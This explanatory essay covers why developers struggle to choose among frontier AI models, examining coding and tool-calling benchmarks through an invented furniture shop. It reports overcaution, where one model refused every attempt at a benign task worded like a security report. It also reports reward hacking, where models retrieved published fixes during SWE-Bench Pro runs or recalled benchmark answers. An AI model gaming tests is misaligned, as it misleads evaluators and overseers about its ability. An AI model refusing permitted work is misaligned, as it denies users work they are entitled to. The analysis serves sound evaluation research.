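# Why it is hard for developers to choose among fast-changing frontier AI models

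## What does a developer choosing a model need to know, and what is published?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of these models. Other businesses build software that sends text to a model over the internet, and they pay for both the text they send and the text they get back. New models appear every few weeks, so developers of this software have to keep deciding whether to switch. Most of the public evidence for that decision is scores on benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods.

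### What a developer chooses

Developers have to choose more than the model itself. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that measures models' abilities, speed and prices, distinguishes a model's creator, which trained it, from its provider, which runs it on its own servers and sells access. These are sometimes the same company, but often several providers sell the same model at different prices and speeds. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A model that is supposed to act, rather than just reply, also needs an agent harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a loop in which to act. A developer chooses all of these together, and changing any of them can change the results.

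Accuracy, speed and cost also affect one another. Rossi (2026), in *What LLM should you use for AI coding?*, points out that a more accurate model may need fewer rounds of correction and so cost less overall, while a faster, sloppier one may get through its mistakes sooner. Rossi quotes Jamie Turner, founder of the software company Convex, who would rather have 80% correct code in two seconds than 95% correct code in two minutes. That preference seems right for an engineer who is watching the output and will catch the errors, but wrong for a system that pays out money unsupervised.

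### An invented team and its questions

Larkfield, an invented company, sells furniture online. Its support agent handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy, and either issues the refund or passes the case to a person. It looks up orders and issues refunds through tool calling, in which the model sends structured requests to outside software. Larkfield's dozen engineers also use a coding agent that reads the shop's code, edits it and runs the tests. If a new model comes out with better scores than the one Larkfield uses, what would the team have to find out?

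The team most needs to know whether the new model does better on Larkfield's refunds and code. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. But the team also needs to know how consistent the model is, which may not be clear from the pass rate. Suppose the agent gets 95% of 400 daily requests right. If the 20 failures all involve orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card, the team can send those orders to a person. But if the failures involve different kinds of orders every day, someone has to check all 400 requests.

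Cost takes more arithmetic than a price list suggests. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, and models differ a lot in how many tokens they spend before they finish. At $4 per million tokens, a model that uses 30,000 tokens on a refund costs 12 cents. At $10 per million, a terser one that uses 8,000 costs 8 cents. Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task that takes such differences into account, though for its own tasks. It also publishes a "blended" price:

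blended price = 0.7 × cached input + 0.2 × fresh input + 0.1 × output

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a discount. Larkfield's refund agent resends the same long policy with every message, so its costs might come close to this mix, but the coding agent's might not. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models earned perfect scores, costs among the successful models differed by a factor of 53, and speed differed by a factor of 22.

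Speed has several meanings. A customer in a chat window cares about the wait for the first word of the answer, including any time the model spends reasoning, while an engineer who leaves a coding agent working over lunch cares about the time to a finished change.

The team also needs to know how reliably a model follows instructions. If Larkfield's policy forbids refunds above $200 without a person's approval, a more capable model that sometimes fails to follow that rule is worse for this job. Finally, the team needs to know about regressions, which are tasks that worked with the old model and fail with the new one. The average score can rise despite regressions, because the new model might fix thirty kinds of request and break five.

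Practitioners' priorities cover only part of this list. In May and June 2026, the software company Notion ran a survey with the investor Amplify Partners and the hosting company Vercel, and collected 1,053 responses from people who build with AI. Asked for their top three considerations in choosing a model for production, 67% named accuracy or quality, 53% the ability to work as an agent, and 53% cost. Only 20% named reliability, which Notion treats as uptime in its write-up. None of the top six answers corresponds to consistency across attempts or to regressions.

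*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on choosing models for particular applications, recommends that a team measure each model inside the application, in the configuration the team will use. It also warns that a cheap model can be useless because the provider's quota is too small, a problem that would not appear in any score.

### From a task to a published score

In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents try to resolve 500 real issues from open-source projects, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Each task consists of one issue and the project's code. The evaluator puts the issue and instructions about what to deliver into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The harness then lets the model open files, run commands and make edits until it stops or uses up its budget. One such run produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

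A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the grader is a program that applies the patch and runs the project's tests, but elsewhere it may be a person or another language model, called a model judge. Each task scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator averages the scores, so 400 successes out of 500 tasks make 80%. That percentage goes on a public ranking called a leaderboard. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that an entry on the SWE-bench leaderboards consists of a name, a date, the percentage resolved and a web link. Anyone at Larkfield who wants to know about cost, speed or consistency has to follow the link, and the linked page may not include that information.

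Every step of this path involves a decision that the percentage doesn't show. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is unusually open about its decisions. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it asks the model to reason step by step and gives it no worked examples or standing instructions. It runs most models through the whole benchmark 16 times and reports the mean score with its standard error, which estimates how much the mean might vary by chance. The grader accepts answers only in a prescribed format, which some older models failed to use so often that they scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

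Evaluation settings can change a model's score by more than the differences between models that buyers compare. Anthropic published a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot tell which ones, because publishers often leave out the prompt and other details.

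Some publishers then average the averages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Larkfield's engineers would want the coding score and would learn rather little from the overall one.

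### Who publishes scores, and what they stand to gain

The most visible scores come from model makers, who publish them when they have a new product to sell. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it reports external and internal benchmarks with each release to track progress. A company can have both motives, but outsiders cannot check the internal benchmarks. One example in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, is OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported 73.1% on it for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for the previous model, but gave no results for competitors and did not describe the tasks.

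Independent evaluators don't sell models, but they rely on customers and donors. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants. Its funding page also lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, and includes editorial independence among its criteria for partners. Artificial Analysis earns its money from subscriptions and private benchmarking for AI companies, according to Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with its founders. The founders described a "mystery shopper" policy against manipulation, and said on the podcast Latent Space that nobody can pay them for better results. These safeguards are sensible, but they still leave evaluators partly dependent on the companies whose products they rank.

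University researchers create many benchmarks, and they need to publish. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *More than Marketing?*, one research team lead told them that a paper whose method fails to beat the benchmark "won't get published". This rewards researchers for raising scores on existing tests, whether or not those tests resemble work people do.

Sellers of tools also publish rankings. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks products that check code for faults, and it cites a blog post from DeepSource, a seller, titled "Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins." Martian funded the work and maintains the benchmark. Two of the authors are from Greptile and Augment, whose products are in the ranking, and part of the reference data builds on material those two companies had released. The paper discloses all these connections, which many sellers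 do not do.

### How far scores enter buying decisions

Ganhotra writes that a survey of 100 chief information officers found that companies routinely use external benchmark scores to select models. The description fits *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, an article by Wang, Xu and colleagues that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 10 June 2025. The firm surveyed 100 officers across 15 industries. Its finding is a bit weaker than Ganhotra's paraphrase. Companies increasingly consult external benchmarks as an "initial filter", but their own tests and their developers' opinions remain critical. One leader told the firm, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback."

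The article's passage on benchmarks names only one external benchmark, LM Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. It does not mention that Andreessen Horowitz owns part of LM Arena. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) reported on 21 May 2025, twenty days before the survey article appeared, that the firm and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's portfolio, had led a $100 million round for the new company, LMArena. The company was valued at $1.7 billion by January 2026, when Andreessen Horowitz invested again, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, Cooley.

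The investment is a reason to discount the choice of example. It is a weaker reason to doubt the modest finding that buyers start with scores and then run trials, since Hardy and colleagues, who are mostly at Stanford University, heard much the same in interviews. A low score could rule a model out, but a high one did not get it deployed. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. The interviews cannot establish how common this is, because they covered nineteen people, all in the United States and only eight of them in product work. The survey also fits Ganhotra's essay poorly, because the essay is about coding leaderboards, not sites where people vote on answers.

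Investors' surveys need to be read with care. Menlo Ventures (2025), which backs Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that Anthropic had the largest share of business usage, at 32% to OpenAI's 25%. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, found OpenAI in the lead in both its earlier survey and the next one, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026), which disclosed the investment. The samples and measures differ, so both firms' results may be accurate. Menlo Ventures also concluded that buyers switch models for performance and not to save money, whereas one of Andreessen Horowitz's respondents said that price matters much more now that most models perform well enough for most tasks.

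Menlo Ventures found that 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider over the past year, 23% had not switched at all, and 11% had changed provider. A leader in the 2025 Andreessen Horowitz survey said that changing models could now take a lot of engineering time because the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for its agents. In Notion's survey, 81% of respondents used more than one model, and 26% ran several on a task and compared the outputs. None of these surveys measured how often a published score decided a purchase.

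### Three questions to ask of any score

So when a new model scores better, Larkfield faces three questions, and a good answer to one does not help with the others.

A developer needs to know whether a benchmark score is correct, because tasks can be faulty and graders can reject good work. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark that it had recommended, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. People with access to the tasks and results can check whether a score is correct without knowing anything about Larkfield.

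A developer needs to know whether a benchmark resembles the team's work. Even a flawless test of bug fixing in open-source projects may be a poor guide to how a model will perform on an old furniture shop's code, and it doesn't test how the model handles refunds. Only someone who knows the work can judge how close the resemblance is. A developer in Hardy and colleagues' study thought that to learn which model suits a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task".

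A developer needs to know whether a test result will still be useful next month, because even a correct score on a relevant test describes models that may soon have successors. Menlo Ventures reports that within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025, the share of Anthropic's users on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 16%. A team that had just finished a careful trial of the older model would have had sound results for a model that most other Anthropic users no longer used.

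## Do coding benchmarks show which model will write better code for a given project?

A coding score is useful to Larkfield's engineers if a model that does well on other people's bugs also does well on theirs. The best-known scores come from SWE-bench and benchmarks that copy its method, and most of the problems with these scores come from how that method creates tasks.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

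SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests models on work that programmers have already finished. On GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code, people report bugs or request features by opening issues. A programmer writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge it into the project. For each resolved issue in SWE-bench, the model gets the code as it was just before the fix and has to write its own fix.

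The tests that decide the score are short programs that check how the code behaves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. The model's code must pass all of the tests, which the model doesn't see.

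This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, since real users had these problems. But the tests come from the same project history as the fix, and developers wrote them to check that fix without considering other solutions. The fix is also on the internet, where a model can learn it during training or find it later.

SWE-bench also covers a narrow range of software. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives the full set as 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. All 12 use Python, and more than half of the tasks come from two of them: 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, a library for algebra.

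Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, so it had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict about how a model wrote its fix. In 18.8%, they checked for things the task had never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

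The task pylint-4551 has overly strict tests. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its components draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this happened to write a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name before they do anything else. The issue doesn't mention the name, so if a model fixes the diagrams perfectly but calls its helper something else, the tests crash on loading and the model gets no credit.

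The tests for sympy-18199 check for requirements that the task description leaves out. The description covers only one bug in a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The function sometimes missed a root of zero. The pull request that fixed this bug also resolved two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

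The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. Across the whole benchmark, 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were found faulty. That is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362, and it is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If a model can hardly pass 16% of the tasks without guessing, a realistic ceiling is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A gap of a point or two between leading models could easily depend on which one guessed more function names correctly.

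OpenAI also found contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or answers, so some models may not have needed to guess details missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a new Django option that the task description did not spell out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option at about that time. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording for certain tasks.

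So all three models had seen at least some of the answers. The experiment did not measure how much this raised each model's score, which someone choosing among them would need to know. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, taken from both public and private projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI audited those tasks in July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that 30%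 of the tasks were broken overall and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks would score at most 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. To reach that score, a model that passed every sound task would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. A model that passed 90% of the sound tasks would have to pass 58% of the broken ones.

This is possible because a broken task can be too easy as well as too hard, as its tests may check only part of what it requires. Suppose Larkfield wanted its shop to stop accepting discount codes on both sale items and gift cards, but the only test covered a sale item. A patch that left out gift cards would pass. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. A model can also pass an unfairly strict test if it already knows the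 original fix, because it will use the names the test requires without being told them.

Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark, used a model to judge whether patches for 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the benchmark's own tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, a model that solved every task without inside knowledge would score 76%. That figure is rough, because 30 tasks are a small sample and Datacurve had a product to promote, but it gives another reason to doubt that the 80.3% score came entirely from skill at fixing bugs.

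A fault in a benchmark distorts the comparison between models if it helps some more than others, as when only some models already know the answer to a task. A bad task that every model fails lowers all the scores without changing the ranking.

### Models that found the published fix

A model can find an answer during the test as well as before it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and makes its own models. "Reward hacking" here means passing a test in a way its designers did not intend. Cursor had an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort, without telling it which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out.

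Cursor then restricted the models' access to published fixes and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on retrieved fixes. They accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but the model lost only 14 points without them, so it could apparently solve most of those problems by itself. The restrictions also blocked most ordinary internet use, which may explain some of the drop.

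The drops were also uneven, which is more serious for a buyer. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro, while Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Jain also gives results for 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting came first both with and without the restrictions. With the restrictions, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. Those two had originally been less than three points apart.

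Cursor has an interest here, because the article also recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own as an example. But the article also reports a result unfavorable to Cursor, whose model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same problem and a repaired version of the benchmark. SWE-bench's maintainers have also made repairs, and Cursor had been using copies from before those repairs. Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore come from versions with different access to the answers.

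Looking up a known fix is sensible in ordinary work, and Larkfield would be happy for its coding agent to do it, but nobody has published fixes for the bugs in Larkfield's own checkout page.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a patch that passes fair tests without any help may be code that nobody wants. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research organization METR, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models and said whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which patches were by AI models.

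The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers evidently differ over what is good enough, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score, and a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores. The reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

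Some patches were rejected over style or a project's conventions, but others, more seriously, had not really fixed the problem or had broken other code. METR also found a difference that the tests did not show. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, even though Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each contributed a similar number of passing patches (60 to 63). Larkfield would care about this difference, since its engineers have to maintain the code.

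The study probably makes the models look less useful than they are. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, which human programmers usually get. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is old by now. However, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. METR also says it is not arguing against using benchmarks to compare models. The study is more useful as a warning against merging whatever passes the tests than as a prediction of how much a team would get out of an agent it supervises.

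### DeepSWE: new problems without published answers

Several organizations have since built benchmarks that avoid some of these faults. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. The tasks are new, and nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no published fix to remember or find. Agents work without internet access. Each task has its own human-written grader, which checks what the finished software does, regardless of how its functions are named. The tasks are also large. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

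In the audit that found so many errors in SWE-Bench Pro's grading, DeepSWE's graders accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. Datacurve was auditing its own benchmark, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis has also replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. New tasks still need maintenance. Within weeks, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that unreliable tests had been removed and tasks affected by changes in outside software had been repaired. The models' ranking stayed about the same.

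The scores at the top of the ranking are close. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Cognition's own SWE-2 at 73.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%.

### FrontierCode: code that a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and the SWE models, also runs a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code, a question close to METR's. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, which can include style and readability.

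One of the grading methods deals with the problem in pylint-4551 by having a language model adjust the tests to match the names in the patch, so a correct fix doesn't fail because it gives a function an unexpected name.

Other criteria reject code that works. One task requires the model to add a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails. Lu and colleagues explain that if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, the warning would be split between two places.

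OpenAI would count a test as faulty if it rejected working code for a reason nobody could have worked out. No programmer could have deduced the name `get_annotation` from the issue in pylint-4551, but a careful one might well have foreseen the split warning. This criterion therefore seems defensible, though deciding what a programmer could have foreseen takes judgment. A FrontierCode score is most informative for teams whose reviewers would object to the same things as these maintainers.

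Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a coding benchmark released in October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. More of its grading criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also finds the same bug elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

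Cognition's own model, SWE-2, did badly on the new version. When the company introduced it in September, it reported a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scores 23.9%, and it drops from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compares on both versions. SWE-2 may be worse at large changes, or Cognition may have tuned it too closely to the older tasks, but the scores don't show which. Cognition keeps the benchmark's tasks private, so it is somewhat reassuring that the company published a result that hurts its own product. As a further safeguard, since version 1.1 a run gets zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

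### Real-SWE: code from private companies

Most of Larkfield's code has never been public, and neither has the code in Real-SWE. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that real companies licensed for the benchmark. One task deals with a problem familiar to online shops, invoices that go out without tax. The agent has to fix this for businesses that each handle tax differently, while charging no tax to exempt customers. It must work out many of the details from the code and from connected services.

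Specific Labs tested eight models, each in a harness that engineers would really use with it, and ran every task eight times, for 640 runs in all. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol last with 16.2%. Five of the models also appear in Cognition's September table:

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 33.8% |
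| Grok 4.6 | 67.5% | 48.0% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% | 16.2% |

Of these five models, Fable 5.1 ranks last on DeepSWE but first on Real-SWE, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second on DeepSWE and last on Real-SWE. A team that chose Sol over Fable for its five-point lead on DeepSWE would have picked the worse model for these companies' code.

This reversal is weak evidence. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one task that one model always solves and another never solves makes a ten-point difference. Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to four runs out of 80. The harnesses also differ between models, which affects scores. Specific Labs chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, on code that outsiders cannot read. Real-SWE may resemble Larkfield's work more closely than any other benchmark here, but its results are among the least certain.

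### Agents on Rails: one framework in detail

Another approach is to test models on a single technology. The Rails Foundation, which promotes the website-building framework Ruby on Rails, commissioned the software consultancy Evil Martians to find out which models write good Rails code (Rails Foundation, *Agents on Rails*, 2026). For the first report, Kryukov and Petrov (*Agents on Rails*, 2026) had eight models each attempt 21 small tasks three times in a real Rails application. The 504 runs cost $491 in total.

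Claude Opus 5 did best, with 92%. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73%, and its 63 runs cost 91 cents in total, while Opus cost 132 times as much. Claude Fable 5 would probably have come first if it had not refused all three attempts at one task, whose wording resembled a security report. An average score would not show this refusal, which matters to a team that gives its agent security work.

The benchmark also recorded whether models used features that Rails already provides, which the tests did not check. Each task was easiest to solve with one of these features, but the task descriptions never named it, and models mostly wrote their own version instead. Even Fable 5, which used the built-in feature most often, did so in only 35% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 8%. The models' own versions usually passed the tests, but as Kryukov and Petrov point out, the team then has to maintain that code.

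The Rails Foundation wants agents to do well with Rails, and it shows its leaderboard on a page titled *Rails is built for AI*. Evil Martians lists AI harnesses among its services in *Rails Foundation*, an account of the project on its own site. Neither interest gives an obvious reason to favor one model over another. The benchmark compares models only on Rails, so it can't show whether Rails suits AI better than other frameworks do.

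The small tasks soon became too easy. In the first report, every model solved six of the 21 tasks in every run. By September 2026 two models were tied at 92%, and the Rails Foundation (2026) wrote that the set was "starting to run out of room." This is called saturation, which happens when the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. The foundation has since added feature requests and longer projects.

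### The case for an audit trail

Ganhotra thinks no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, a published record of how the benchmark's makers checked it. The record would describe any manual review and what the reviewers removed. It would also list details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention, along with what the makers did about leaked answers and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part should have a separate score. Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

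The separate score would probably be the most useful part. Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark and model B scores 77%, but on the sound tasks alone A scores 76% and B scores 78%. A's lead comes entirely from the faulty tasks. Nobody can use OpenAI's audits to do this calculation for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

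Model makers already disclose a little. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that they kept reporting the scores anyway. Readers can't tell from such footnotes how much to doubt the scores.

Some benchmarks come closer to what Ganhotra has in mind. The Rails Foundation publishes the raw runs from its benchmark, so anyone can see what a model did. In *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, Snorkel AI notes beside the scores for Senior SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, that models had repeatedly copied existing fixes and that five tasks no longer count.

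Public benchmark tasks may end up in the next model's training data. Cognition gives this as its reason for keeping FrontierCode private. Ganhotra's proposal mostly avoids the problem because a benchmark's makers could publish the results of their checks without releasing the tasks, though readers would still have to trust the makers.

### What large gaps can still show

Critics have shown that small differences in benchmark scores are unreliable, but there is decent evidence that large ones reflect real differences between models.

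Cognition's September table covers seven models and four benchmarks. Cognition's older model, SWE-1.7, comes last on all four, and its 37.7% on DeepSWE is almost 30 points behind the next model. First place varies more, with GPT-6 Astra leading on three benchmarks and SWE-2 on the other. Rankings were also similar on the two versions of FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, and excluding SWE-2, only the bottom two models swapped places, having been 0.3 points apart.

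The Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* analysis approaches the question through individual tasks. It fits a simple formula to 36,289 results from 68 test subjects, which are models in particular configurations:

p = σ(θ − z + c)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, z is the task's difficulty, and c adjusts for the conditions of the test. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When c is zero, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the formula gave the success a higher probability 84.5% of the time.

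A formula with one number for each model and one for each task predicts DeepSWE results fairly well, which would be surprising if the scores were mostly noise. But part of that accuracy must come from knowing which tasks are hard, and that doesn't help distinguish the models. The formula also predicts results only on DeepSWE's own tasks, so it can't show that a model's ability there carries over to a project for a furniture shop.

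The agreement between benchmarks has a similar weakness because most of them use open-source projects. Models that do well on that kind of code could lose their advantage on a company's private systems. GPT-5.6 Sol's last place on Real-SWE may be an example of this, but ten tasks are too few to establish it.

Larkfield could reasonably use these scores to drop a model like SWE-1.7 from its list without trying it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are harder to choose between because Astra is ahead on DeepSWE and FrontierCode 1.1, Fable is ahead on Real-SWE, and none of the three benchmarks contains any of Larkfield's code.

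## What do tool-calling benchmarks measure?

Larkfield's refund agent has to talk with a customer, follow a policy and change records in the shop's database. Coding scores are a poor guide to how well a model will do this, but tool-calling benchmarks test this kind of work. They differ mostly in what the grader examines, which may be the request a model sends to a tool, the state of the database afterward, or the model's final answer.

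### How one refund can go wrong

Suppose a customer writes that a side table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for her money back. Her order contains the table, at $140, and a lamp, at $95. The agent should look up the order, check the policy, confirm the amount with her and refund $140 to her card. To make the payment, it sends a request like this:

`issue_refund(order="L-2071", item="side table", amount=140)`

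Here `issue_refund` is the tool, and the values in parentheses are its arguments.

The agent might call the wrong tool, such as one that issues store credit. It might call the right tool with a wrong argument, such as $235, the price of the whole order. It might take steps in the wrong order and refund the customer before she has confirmed. If she argues that the lamp is no use without the table, it might refund both, which breaches Larkfield's policy that a person must approve refunds above $200. Or it might tell her that the money is on its way when the payment system has returned an error and no money has been sent. Larkfield would probably not learn of that last mistake until she wrote again a week later.

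### BFCL: checking the request

The simplest way to grade the agent is to check its request. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) uses a program to split the request into the tool's name and its arguments and compare them with the expected ones. That would catch both the store credit and the $235. The check is quick, and the same request always gets the same verdict. In longer tasks, BFCL also runs the requests in a simulated system and compares the system's state with the expected state.

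That second comparison can be too strict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four tool-calling benchmarks, including version 4 of BFCL. In one group of 50 longer tasks, the model was marked as failing 25, 20 of them because the states did not match. Some of those 20 were real failures, in which the model had skipped a required action. In others, the state differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the task, or the test had stopped before the model could correct itself. Larkfield's agent could refund the right amount to the right card and still fail because of a stray period in the notes.

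### τ-bench: checking the database

*τ-bench* (2024) tests agents through conversation because customers rarely give all the details at once. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading or changing the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one state that correct handling would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed.

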